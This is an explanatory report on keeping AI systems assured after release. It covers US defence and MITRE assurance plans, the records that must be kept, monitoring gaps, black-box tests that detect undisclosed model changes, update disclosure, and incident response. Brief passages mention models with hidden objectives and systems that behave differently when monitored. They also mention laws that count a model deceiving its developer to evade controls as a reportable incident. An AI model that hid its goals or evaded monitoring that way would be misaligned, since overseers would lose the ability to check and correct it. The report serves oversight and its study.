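# Incidents, modifications and emerging risks after release in AI assurance plans

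## What is an AI assurance plan, and what does it require after release?

An AI assurance plan is a document that records why an AI system is fit for use and what has to happen for that judgement to stay true. It is based on the safety plans that developers of machinery and electronic control systems already write. The part of the plan that applies after release matters more for AI than for most equipment. A model's behaviour can change because the developer retrains it, because incoming data stop resembling the training data, or because users find purposes that nobody tested. Tests from before release then become a poorer guide to what the system will do. The plan therefore also covers monitoring, accidents, changes to the system and new risks while the system is in service, as well as the events that require someone to review the original judgement.

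Staff of the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a detailed version, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), with co-authors from Johns Hopkins University and from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They wanted to get AI into service faster as well as more safely. They said many promising uses had stalled because developers could not tell what testing and approval would require. The framework is a proposal and does not bind any programme.

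### Claims, cases and plans

Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that an AI system, operating within its defined scope, will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk throughout its life. An assurance claim is a statement that the system's stakeholders must have that confidence in. Every system has the same top-level claim, that within its scope it will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" for as long as it exists, and has narrower claims under it. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a claim is true. The assurance plan describes the technical and managerial work needed to build that case and later keep it valid. A system is assured once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it.

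*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) describes, for example, a prototype hospital robot from MITRE that drives to a patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. The top-level claim would be that the robot delivers correct readings to the right record without unacceptable risk, on the wards and for the patients within its scope. A narrower claim might be that it does not confuse one patient with another. The assurance case would be the argument for these claims, with the supporting test results. The assurance plan would list the tests and the people who accept the results. It would also specify who reviews the robot's errors in service and what must happen before anyone installs new software.

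Kapusta and colleagues adapt their risk vocabulary from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the robot mistaking one patient for another. A mishap is an event that results in harm, which most other writers on AI call an incident. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. They also count damage to mission outcomes as harm, so a system that hurts nobody but keeps giving useless advice can still fail its assurance case.

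Some parts of an assurance case can become false after release even if nobody changes the system. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a study of a digital replica of UK airspace, builds its case from a top-level goal claim, property claims about particular features, the evidence for them, and a separate record of assumptions. Changes in traffic patterns or users' habits can make an assumption false. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI that acts through a physical body, therefore recommends stating, alongside the evidence, which changes or observations require restriction or revalidation. Kapusta and colleagues include such triggers in the assurance plan.

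### From preparation to maintenance

The framework has three phases, and Kapusta and colleagues expect developers to move back and forth between them.

In the first, *prepare for assurance*, the developer describes the system and the need it serves, defines its scope (including foreseeable misuse), writes the claims, and decides what evidence each claim needs and who will review it. The last of the eight steps is to write eleven protocols for maintaining assurance, including those for incidents, modifications, emerging risks and reassessment. By writing them this early, the developer sets the rules for reopening an approval before a running service depends on that approval.

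In the second phase, *establish assurance*, the developer repeatedly plans and carries out assessments, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. Assessments include audits, surveys and simulations as well as tests. Early rounds explore possible hazards, and later ones test the system in realistic conditions. The phase ends when the reviewers accept the top-level assurance case, and the developer then has an assured system and an approved plan.

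*Maintain assurance* begins when the system enters the field and lasts as long as it operates. From then on, the system stays assured only while it operates within scope, it remains effective, and its risks remain acceptable. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. If the hospital tested its robot with adults, sending it to a children's ward takes it out of scope, even if every reading is right. New furniture in the corridors might make the robot lose its way more often on its usual ward, which would reduce its effectiveness and perhaps little else. If nurses stop double-checking the robot's readings, the same error rate leads to more wrong treatment, so the risk can become unacceptable without any change in the robot.

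Kapusta and colleagues attach these conditions because an AI system's performance is likely to change after deployment and its failures often take unexpected forms. In their view, a declaration of assurance must depend on the activities that maintain it. An operator who stops monitoring therefore loses the assurance even if nothing has gone wrong, because nobody can tell whether the three conditions still hold.

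### What has to happen during service

The maintenance phase consists of ten parallel activities. Some are continuous, some are periodic, and some start only in response to an event. Kapusta and colleagues leave the exact timetable to each plan, but their descriptions indicate which of these three groups most activities belong to.

| Activity | What it involves | When |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor operations | Watch for anomalies, falling performance, data drift and signs of mishaps | Continuously |
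| Collect other information | Gather operators' feedback, new regulations, and records of deployments, maintenance and failures | Continuously |
| Communicate with stakeholders | Pass on the system's status, modifications, decisions and incidents | Throughout service, as news arises |
| Review the information | Look for new risks and for parts of the plan that need revision | Periodically |
| Maintain plans and protocols | Keep the documents in step with the system | Periodically, and after reviews |
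| Reassess the system | Examine the system again, much as in the second phase | Periodically, and on certain events |
| Manage modifications and versions | Review change requests, including retraining, and verify that each site runs the correct version | On a request, with checks on versions in between |
| Address emerging risks | Deal with risks and concerns that come to light | On an event |
| Address incidents | Find causes, limit harm and prevent a repeat | On an event |
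| Other planned work | Train operators, service equipment, retrain the model on schedule | As the plan sets out |

The event-driven work depends on the continuous work. People can respond to an incident only after a monitor or operator detects it, and some risks show up only when a reviewer reads many small observations together.

The framework calls for reassessment at regular intervals, when the system undergoes a major change, and when someone identifies a potential unanticipated risk. Regular reassessments catch gradual changes that have gone unnoticed. Because the risk need only be "potential", a reasonable suspicion is enough, and nobody has to wait for harm.

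Incidents are not on the list of events that trigger reassessment. On a strict reading, an incident leads to reassessment only if it points to a risk that the assurance case missed, or if the repair amounts to a major change. If stakeholders knew of a risk and accepted it, and incidents then occur about as often as they expected, the framework requires a response to each incident but leaves the earlier judgement standing. This is reasonable up to a point, because accepting a risk means accepting that it will sometimes come true. But the outcome then depends heavily on who decides whether the risk was anticipated, and a developer with a system in service has an interest in deciding that it was. The reassessment protocol must name its own triggering events, so a plan can close this gap by including any serious incident among them. Findings during maintenance can also send a system back to either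 of the earlier phases.

Kapusta and colleagues do not say how long a regular interval is or how large a change must be to count as major. They prescribe no acceptable level of performance or risk, no assessment methods and no division of roles, and they advise developers to seek guidance from their own organisations. They leave these matters open deliberately, because the framework has to work with the department's existing procedures for safety, cybersecurity and acquisition, and because a logistics forecaster and an autonomous vehicle need different limits. The drawback is that developers draft the conditions under which their own approvals reopen. Someone must approve the plan and could object to weak conditions, but the framework does not specify who. Kapusta and colleagues conclude that practical use will need more detail.

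### MITRE's earlier plan and its robot

Much of this structure comes from MITRE's process of 2024, and Kapusta worked on both. Robbins and colleagues define assurance a little differently, as a process of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life. They call the assurance plan a "living document", which its users update as new risks or issues appear. Beside components on managing the work and describing the system, it has six for the life cycle:

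- **LA1, documentation and communication:** how people record, maintain and share assurance information.
- **LA2, configuration management:** how they keep the correct versions of components and settings in place.
- **LA3, change management:** what they must do to change the system and work out the consequences, and which changes may require them to apply the assurance process again.
- **LA4, issue management:** what they track, who is responsible, how incident reports come in, and the deadlines for reviewing and resolving each issue.
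- **LA5, monitoring:** how the system is to be watched and by whom, with audits and automatic data recording as options.
- **LA6, verification and validation:** the tests for assurance requirements and for the likelihood and impact of risks.

The 2025 framework keeps nearly all of this and adds separate protocols for emerging risks and reassessment. The older plan is more demanding in two ways. LA3 covers changes in the operating environment as well as in the system, so a new setting can restart the process even when the software is identical. LA4 requires deadlines and named responsible parties, while Kapusta and colleagues ask only for prompt and effective action. Robbins and colleagues also give an example of how duties could be divided after deployment, which organisations can adapt. End users report incidents, and separate monitors track the risks and alert the programme office and the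 regulator when a risk is no longer acceptable. The regulator reviews the monitoring results before extending permission to operate.

MITRE tried the process in several quick pilots but reports only the hospital robot in detail. Two hazards stood out early. Misidentifying a patient could put vital signs in the wrong record and lead to the wrong treatment. Localization failure, in which the robot loses track of where it is, would mostly waste time and delay care, but the team expected it to happen often. The team redesigned the software so that a misidentification would require several unlikely, independent failures, and added a separate positioning system, in effect an indoor GPS, to check the robot's location.

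The team then repeated the process and found 58 risks in the completed robot. The new components had introduced new ways to fail, which shows that even safety fixes need assessment. The team tested offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, and judged the risks adequately controlled.

The pilot team wrote a change management plan for the period after release, under which each change would go through review, automatic tests and possibly further evaluation before it reached the robot. They did not put the plan into operation, and the other life-cycle components also remained concepts. The pilot therefore provides evidence that the process can find and reduce risks before release, but no evidence about maintenance.

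### Whether other US defence rules fill the gaps

US defence acquisition rules supply only some of the thresholds and triggers that an AI programme needs after release. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) tests the planning rules for the department's main software-buying route on two imaginary programmes, an AI targeting aid and a conventional flight planner. The rules on long-term support were sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting aid, they supported monitoring, rollback and performance standards for new versions, but supplied no baseline for detecting drift and no clear trigger for retraining or reauthorization. Lugo and Davis warn that a programme office may treat a material change of model as an ordinary software update. One analyst did all the coding, so the finding is an expert's reading of the rules and is limited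 evidence of how real programmes behave.

The armed services also differ in the evidence they require. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that each service's test authority decides what an assurance case must contain, with no joint standard for its format or for acceptable risk. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, recommends automated drift detection and a yearly update of the assurance case for every fielded AI system, whereas Kapusta and colleagues do not specify an interval. The department is under pressure to move quickly. A January 2026 memorandum calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, but authorization to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months.

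U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the yearly defence authorization act, requires the department to complete a common assessment framework by June 1, 2027, including "time periods for validating" AI models. The department must assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The section leaves open whether the validation periods will govern checks after release as well as before it.

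Programmes are meanwhile going ahead without that standard. The department reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one use case each. Three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The sample is small, but such monitoring is the most basic activity of the maintenance phase.

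## What information must be kept about a released system?

Monitoring results are useful only if someone has kept a description of the system to compare them with. An accuracy score means little without the score at approval and a record of which model version produced it. These records are hard to recreate when someone reviews the approval, because by then the supplier may have deleted the old model, and the staff who knew why a test seemed sufficient may have left.

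### Seven records and the decisions that need them

The later decisions in an assurance plan depend on at least seven records.

| Record | What it contains | What nobody can decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | The exact model snapshot, its instructions, filters, tools and settings, and the company that runs it | Whether a fault came from a change, and what to restore |
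| Assessed scope | The uses, users and conditions that the assessment covered | Whether a new use needs a new assessment |
| Test results | Scores, methods and sample outputs, with the version that produced them | Whether a new version is worse, and which tests to repeat |
| Assumptions | What the assessors took for granted, such as nurses double-checking a robot's readings | Whether a change in the surroundings undermines the approval |
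| Monitoring data | Measurements in service, starting from a baseline at release | Whether performance has declined |
| Complaints | Reports from users and affected people, with dates and versions | Whether scattered problems amount to a new risk |
| Change history | Each change, its date, its reason and the person who approved it | Whether small changes add up to a major one |

The version record needs particular care because a model's name identifies only part of what users receive. A developer can retrain the model, or quantize it, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save money. Without changing the model, a developer can also change the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request), the safety filters, or the rules that route requests to different models. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) count any of these changes as a silent update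 if it materially affects users and the provider does not disclose it.

Suppose MITRE's hospital robot starts putting readings in the wrong patient's record. If the hospital has logged only a product name, investigators cannot tell whether the supplier changed the camera software, the patient-matching settings or nothing. They also cannot go back to the configuration that passed the tests.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists such records in detail. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to meet duties under the EU AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Before release, a signatory sends regulators a Model Report that justifies accepting the model's risks. In it, the developer describes every version on the market, supplies the system prompt and explains its assumptions about how people will use the model. The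 developer also includes all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that readers can judge the answers as well as the scores. Finally, it states the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, so that a later reviewer can check for them.

Signatories add a changelog whenever they update the Model Report. The changelog records changes to the report, so it may omit small changes to the model that don't prompt an update. A developer therefore needs a separate history of the system itself. Signatories also keep their records on serious incidents for at least five years. According to the chapter's preamble, the reason to collect information in advance is that information about the lead-up to a serious incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time the developer learns of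 it.

### What to monitor, and who does it

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) sorts the monitoring of released systems into six categories. Rao, Keller and colleagues wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, after three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers.

| Category | Question | Gaps and obstacles |
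|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Projects may lack baselines, and correct answers to compare with often arrive late or never |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research exists on how users and systems change each other's behaviour |
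| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and policies? | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any incident record |

Outcomes that arrive late are especially awkward for an assurance plan. A bank may wait years to learn whether an applicant approved by a model repays the loan, so it cannot tell this month whether the model has become worse. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as a change in the kind of people who apply. Workshop participants also asked for a stated alarm threshold, a deviation from the baseline that would prompt a review.

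Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods or tools. Cost and privacy are also obstacles, since fuller logs cost more to analyse and contain more information that users would rather keep private. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. These findings come from workshop notes and published excerpts, which are good evidence that practitioners recognise the problems but weak evidence of how common each one is.

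The workshops did not settle who should do the monitoring. Participants raised this question repeatedly, and also asked who has to fix any problems it finds. GAO's auditors found the same uncertainty at the Pentagon. MITRE's example of how to divide the duties is one possible answer.

Measure 3.5 of the EU Code requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to gather information on what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They use this information to judge whether the model's risks are still acceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. Signatories that build products on their own model must also monitor it inside those products. The European Commission lists eleven examples of methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse,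 and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Developers can also monitor what third parties cannot see, such as a model's hidden chain of thought, the intermediate text it generates before answering. Signatories have to take the list into account, but no single method on it is compulsory.

Under Measure 3.5, signatories also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought where available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards matters because a filter can hide a dangerous ability that would reappear if someone got round the filter. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential data. They normally cannot delay publication for more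 than 30 business days.

These rights are stronger than those outside researchers usually have, but developers choose the evaluators using criteria they publish themselves. Nobody has quantified "adequate". A developer also does not have to give this access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

### What deployers and developers each see

A deployer, such as a hospital that uses a supplier's model, sees the people involved, the setting and the outcome. Hospital staff know whether doctors follow the system's advice, what happened to the patient afterwards, and whether the hospital has recently replaced its scanners. A developer learns little of this unless the deployer passes it on. Even a developer that runs the model on its own computers sees only the requests and the answers.

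The developer sees the model's internals, the training data, the planned changes and the full test results. It can also compare thousands of customers, so a fault that looks like bad luck in one hospital may form a clear pattern in the developer's logs. This access can determine whether anyone finds a problem. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

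Often a third company, the host, runs the developer's model on its own machines. The host may add filters or reduce numerical precision, and the developer and deployer may not know the details. Deployers also lack full information about how their own staff use AI, because employees may use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer cannot monitor.

Developers can overlook changes in their own service too. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. A customer who ran the same small set of test questions every day might have noticed the problem.

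Law and contracts limit what information the parties can share. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and a developer may have promised business customers not to look at their data. An assurance plan for a bought-in model therefore has to specify in advance that the developer and host will notify the deployer of changes, and that the deployer will report complaints and outcomes to them. If the contract leaves this out, the deployer may no longer be able to identify the system that was approved.

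### Matching a served model to its test results

A deployer or regulator who wants to rely on the test results that developers of large models publish needs to know that they describe the model now in service. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can establish this from public information. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API (the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also looked at seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Together AI.

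Their scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models, and links between safety tests and served versions, plus four more for hosts. One rater did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, an access date and a quotation for each score. The co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores and whether similar evidence had received similar scores, but did not rescore the companies, so nobody has measured how closely two independent raters would agree.

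The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points with 23 and Meta the fewest with 8, though Meta's API was open only to selected users for part of the study, which limited what the rater could verify. The average hides a sharp division between publishing results and tying them to a version:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Gives its models version names or dates | 9 of 9 |
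| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can fix in place | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each general name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 of 9, partially |
| Lets outsiders match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Much of the difficulty in identifying which model was in use comes from general names that stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A customer who used that name throughout would have used several different models, and test results from the first month would have been weak evidence of how the last one behaved. Because DeepSeek documented the releases, a careful customer could have followed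 the changes.

OpenAI published long safety documentation for GPT-5, with results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers can request a dated snapshot of the model, but OpenAI did not specify which snapshot produced which results. An auditor can therefore read the scores and query the model, but cannot match the scores to a particular snapshot.

Anthropic came closest. It documents fixed identifiers for its newer models and states that it ran the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is sensible for estimating the worst case, but those scores do not describe the product that customers use.

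Even a perfect label would not let customers verify which system they are using, because the label comes from the provider. No provider offers a public way to check that the model, system prompt and filters behind an API are the ones that were evaluated, so customers have to take the provider's word for it. Unlike the makers of many other products, the provider can change the product overnight, on its own computers, without any visible sign.

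A model's availability and configuration can also depend on its host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI was the only host that disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from the deployment's contents, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can therefore say exactly which version a test concerned, but has to trust Replicate to report the hash honestly. Since companies already disclose precision and keep identifiable versions in commercial service, technical difficulty is a weak reason for other hosts not to do the same.

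Outsiders who want to run their own tests face contractual limits. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses on competing products that might extend to it. Cohere, which scored second highest in points, explicitly bans benchmarking. Measure 3.5 protects evaluators who receive access under it from retaliation, but other researchers remain subject to the ordinary terms.

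The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal records. Regulators may also know more than the public, because signatories of the EU Code give the EU's AI Office an unredacted Model Report. But that report is still the developer's own description, and hospitals and banks do not receive it. Abraham and Bucknall, who gathered their evidence around May 2026, also propose events that should trigger disclosure or re-evaluation.

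### Detecting undisclosed changes from outside

An outsider can still detect that something has changed by repeatedly asking a model the same question. But answers vary even when nobody has changed the model. Providers usually add randomness deliberately, and results also shift slightly with the hardware and the other requests a machine is handling at the same time. A test has to distinguish a real change from this noise and be cheap enough to run often.

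Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the probabilities behind the answers. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and repeated this many times. For each token *i* they took the average log probability in an earlier batch of replies, aᵢ, and in a later batch, bᵢ. The distance between the batches is the average gap over all *n* tokens:

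S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

To test whether S was larger than chance would produce, they pooled the replies, repeatedly split them at random into two new batches, and counted how often the distance between the batches was at least S. If this rarely happened, they concluded that the model had changed.

The method could detect a single step of additional training in models that the researchers had altered themselves. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints (each is one provider's service of one model) every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be the most stable.

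The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, the 37 changes are still only suspected, even though the researchers used a strict standard for counting them.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities. For the others, Chauvin and colleagues developed a method in 2026 that detects changes to a model from the text of its replies alone. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. A tied prompt produces sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change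 can break the tie.

The researchers first send many short random prompts three times each, keep up to five that produce more than one answer, and record 50 answers to each as a reference. Later they send each of these prompts three times and compare the new answers with the reference. Using several prompts is essential because, if two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will still give the same one three times running in a quarter of cases. The chance of this happening with five independent prompts at once is roughly one in a thousand.

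Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. This match confirms that the method works in the field, but it also shows that a detected change may already be public. A deployer who gets an alarm should check the provider's announcements before suspecting concealment.

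Resellers raise a related problem, because a company that claims to offer a well-known model may secretly substitute a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit that compares the reseller's answers with those of the official service. Honest companies serve the same model with different settings and software, so a crude comparison could wrongly flag an honest reseller. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this variation. It met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 plain honest endpoints, and with a few hundred requests it can detect a provider that substitutes another model 10% of the time.

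These tests leave large gaps for an assurance plan. An alarm tells a deployer that outputs have shifted, but not whether the cause was new training, a new system prompt or a new graphics chip, or whether the system became more dangerous or safer. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing changed. The cheap tests check only the start of the answer, and could miss a change that only makes answers shorter. A provider could also recognise the test questions and answer them from the old model, although discovery would be embarrassing. Providers can also block tests without intending to. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests impossible there.

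Black-box tests also cannot detect changes made before monitoring began. A deployer who starts to monitor in March can learn that the June model differs from the March model, but not whether the March model was the one the developer evaluated. The tests are therefore best used as a low-effort check that prompts someone to question the provider and repeat the important tests, but they cannot replace a version record from the provider.

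### Update opacity and the case against telling everyone everything

Disclosing a change does not guarantee that users understand it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases where even expert users cannot say why a system now gives a different output for the same input. Hatherley named this problem update opacity in 2025. It differs from the complaint that AI systems are black boxes, because people can work well with a system they cannot explain if they have learned from experience when to trust it. An update can make that experience misleading without their noticing.

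Sometimes this happens because nobody kept the relevant records. In other cases the records exist, but they are in a technical file that the user cannot get in time, or in a form that only an engineer could use.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that providers should not announce every change, but should disclose a change when it is large enough to affect how people ought to rely on the system. Providers update some systems so often that users would receive mostly irrelevant notices and soon stop reading them. A doctor in an emergency also cannot study release notes. Stopping all updates would be worse, because the system would gradually cease to fit its surroundings.

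The main example is an imaginary system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait. After eight months in use, new software on the hospitals' scanners alters the images slightly, and the provider retrains the model to compensate. Overall accuracy improves a little, and the update stays within the limits that the regulator's assessment covered. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients and changes its advice in many borderline cases. Four days later, a doctor who does not know about these changes follows the system's advice to wait, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system complied with the rules, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the changes.

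To decide when to disclose, Ferrario and Hatherley propose measuring several properties of the system, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight, and collecting the results in a list m. The provider compares the list after each update, m(tᵢ), with the list at deployment, m(t₀), and informs users if the distance exceeds a limit ε:

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

In the simplest version, Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. The limit is well within the range in which the system remains approved, so the rule catches changes that regulators permit but users would want to know about. Because the rule compares each update with the state at deployment rather than with the previous version, a series of small changes eventually triggers a notice. But once the system is past the limit, every later update that leaves it there triggers another notice, even if that update changes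 almost nothing.

The rule also depends on what the provider chooses to measure. In the stroke example, if the provider listed only overall accuracy, that figure would barely change, and the provider would tell nobody about the elderly patients. The list has to include results for each relevant group of patients, so someone must have foreseen which groups those would be. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the measures and the limit to each provider, and they have not tested whether such notices improve doctors' decisions.

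Notices about an update would vary in detail depending on the reader. The doctor would see a short banner in the program, with the update's date and a warning that advice for patients over 75 may have changed. Hospital managers would receive a structured summary, and auditors a full technical log. The provider would also record that the hospital had acknowledged the notice, so a later investigator could establish who knew what.

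Chauvin and colleagues take the stricter view that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs. They have in mind researchers and software developers, for whom a tiny change can spoil an experiment or break a product. The two positions are compatible if the provider keeps a complete public log and sends warnings only about changes that matter to a particular group of users. The danger of overloading doctors is a reason to send them fewer warnings, but not to leave changes out of the log, because an investigator may later need to know about an update that seemed too small to mention.

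## How are incidents investigated, corrected and reported?

When a released system goes wrong, how someone classifies the event affects how quickly people respond and whether a regulator learns about it.

### Incidents, near misses and security breaches

An incident is an event in which the system caused or contributed to harm. For example, MITRE's hospital robot might enter one patient's heart rate in another patient's record, leading a doctor to give the wrong treatment. If a nurse spots the mix-up in time, it is a near miss. The fault is the same in both cases, so a plan that investigates only incidents misses chances to fix faults before they cause harm. A security breach is unauthorised access to a system or its data. It may lead to an incident, but an intruder can also copy the robot's software without harming any patient.

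Laws use narrower terms. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry has widely criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

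California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses the term "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, through certain acts such as expert help with a biological weapon.
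- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act has the same list.

The EU Code of Practice treats the theft of an advanced model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. Under the Californian and New York definitions, a developer must report the theft only if it later results in death or injury. If nobody is hurt, a Californian company that has signed the Code would therefore have to report the theft to the EU but not to California.

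The theft matters for assurance either way, because the developer's assurance case probably assumed that the developer could filter the model's answers, monitor its use and switch it off. The developer can do none of these things with the stolen copy. A plan therefore needs to define the events that require an internal investigation more broadly than the law defines those that must be reported.

California's definition is broader than the Code's in some cases and narrower in others. California can require a report when a model deceives its developer, even if no one has been harmed, whereas the Code's reporting deadlines all depend on a harm, an infringement or a breach. If a chatbot's bad medical advice contributes to one person's death, a signatory of the Code has to report it, but California requires a report only if the death also fits one of its four categories.

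### From the first alarm to the risk assessment

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts NIST's guide to computer security incidents for developers of advanced AI models. It recommends that developers have contingency plans in case tests before release miss a danger, or users find ways to make a released model more capable. It divides the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. A complete protocol has nine steps after preparation.

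1. Detect the event. Reports can come from monitors, users, outside researchers or the press. Signatories of the EU Code also review police reports, social media and incident databases, and tell customers how to report problems. An analyst then separates real incidents from false alarms and from approved activity, such as a security test that looks like an attack. Staff who see too many false alarms stop reacting, so the analyst also adjusts the monitor.

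2. Rank it by severity. The ranking should reflect the harm that could follow as well as the harm so far. If the hospital robot gets lost, a technician can look at it in the morning. If it confuses two patients even once, someone should wake the person who can take it out of service. The plan has to name that person, and a substitute.

3. Contain the harm. People often have to do this before they understand the cause, because the harm may continue while they investigate. Some responses must be automatic, since nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen once a model has sent them. For the others, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that several people could share the authority to act. They mention the cord that lets any worker on Toyota's production line stop it.

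4. Preserve the evidence. Restoring an old version can overwrite the settings and logs that would explain the fault. Staff should first save the exact configuration and the inputs and outputs involved, because a model may answer the same question differently next time. The EU AI Act has a rule on this in Article 73, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the amendments of July 2026. A provider may not carry out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Article 73 does not mention emergency containment, so a careful provider would save a copy and notify the authority early.

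5. Find the causes. Investigators can run the same inputs on the version that passed the original assessment. If it fails too, the assessment probably missed something. If it works, a later change is the likely cause. Sometimes the system behaves exactly as it did at approval and the surroundings have changed, for instance because nurses no longer double-check the readings. Each of these findings undermines a different part of the assurance case.

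6. Correct the fault. The repair may involve the model, a filter, a tool or the way people work with the system. O'Brien and colleagues warn that training a model with human feedback steers it away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability. If the problem is a dangerous ability, someone may find a way to bring it out again.

7. Test the correction. Testers repeat the inputs that caused the incident, try variations on them, and rerun older tests, because a repair can bring new ways to fail, as MITRE's safety fixes did. Restoring service in stages limits the damage if the tests missed something. O'Brien and colleagues compare this with vaccine trials, where a safety board can recommend restarting slowly with more tests after a participant falls ill.

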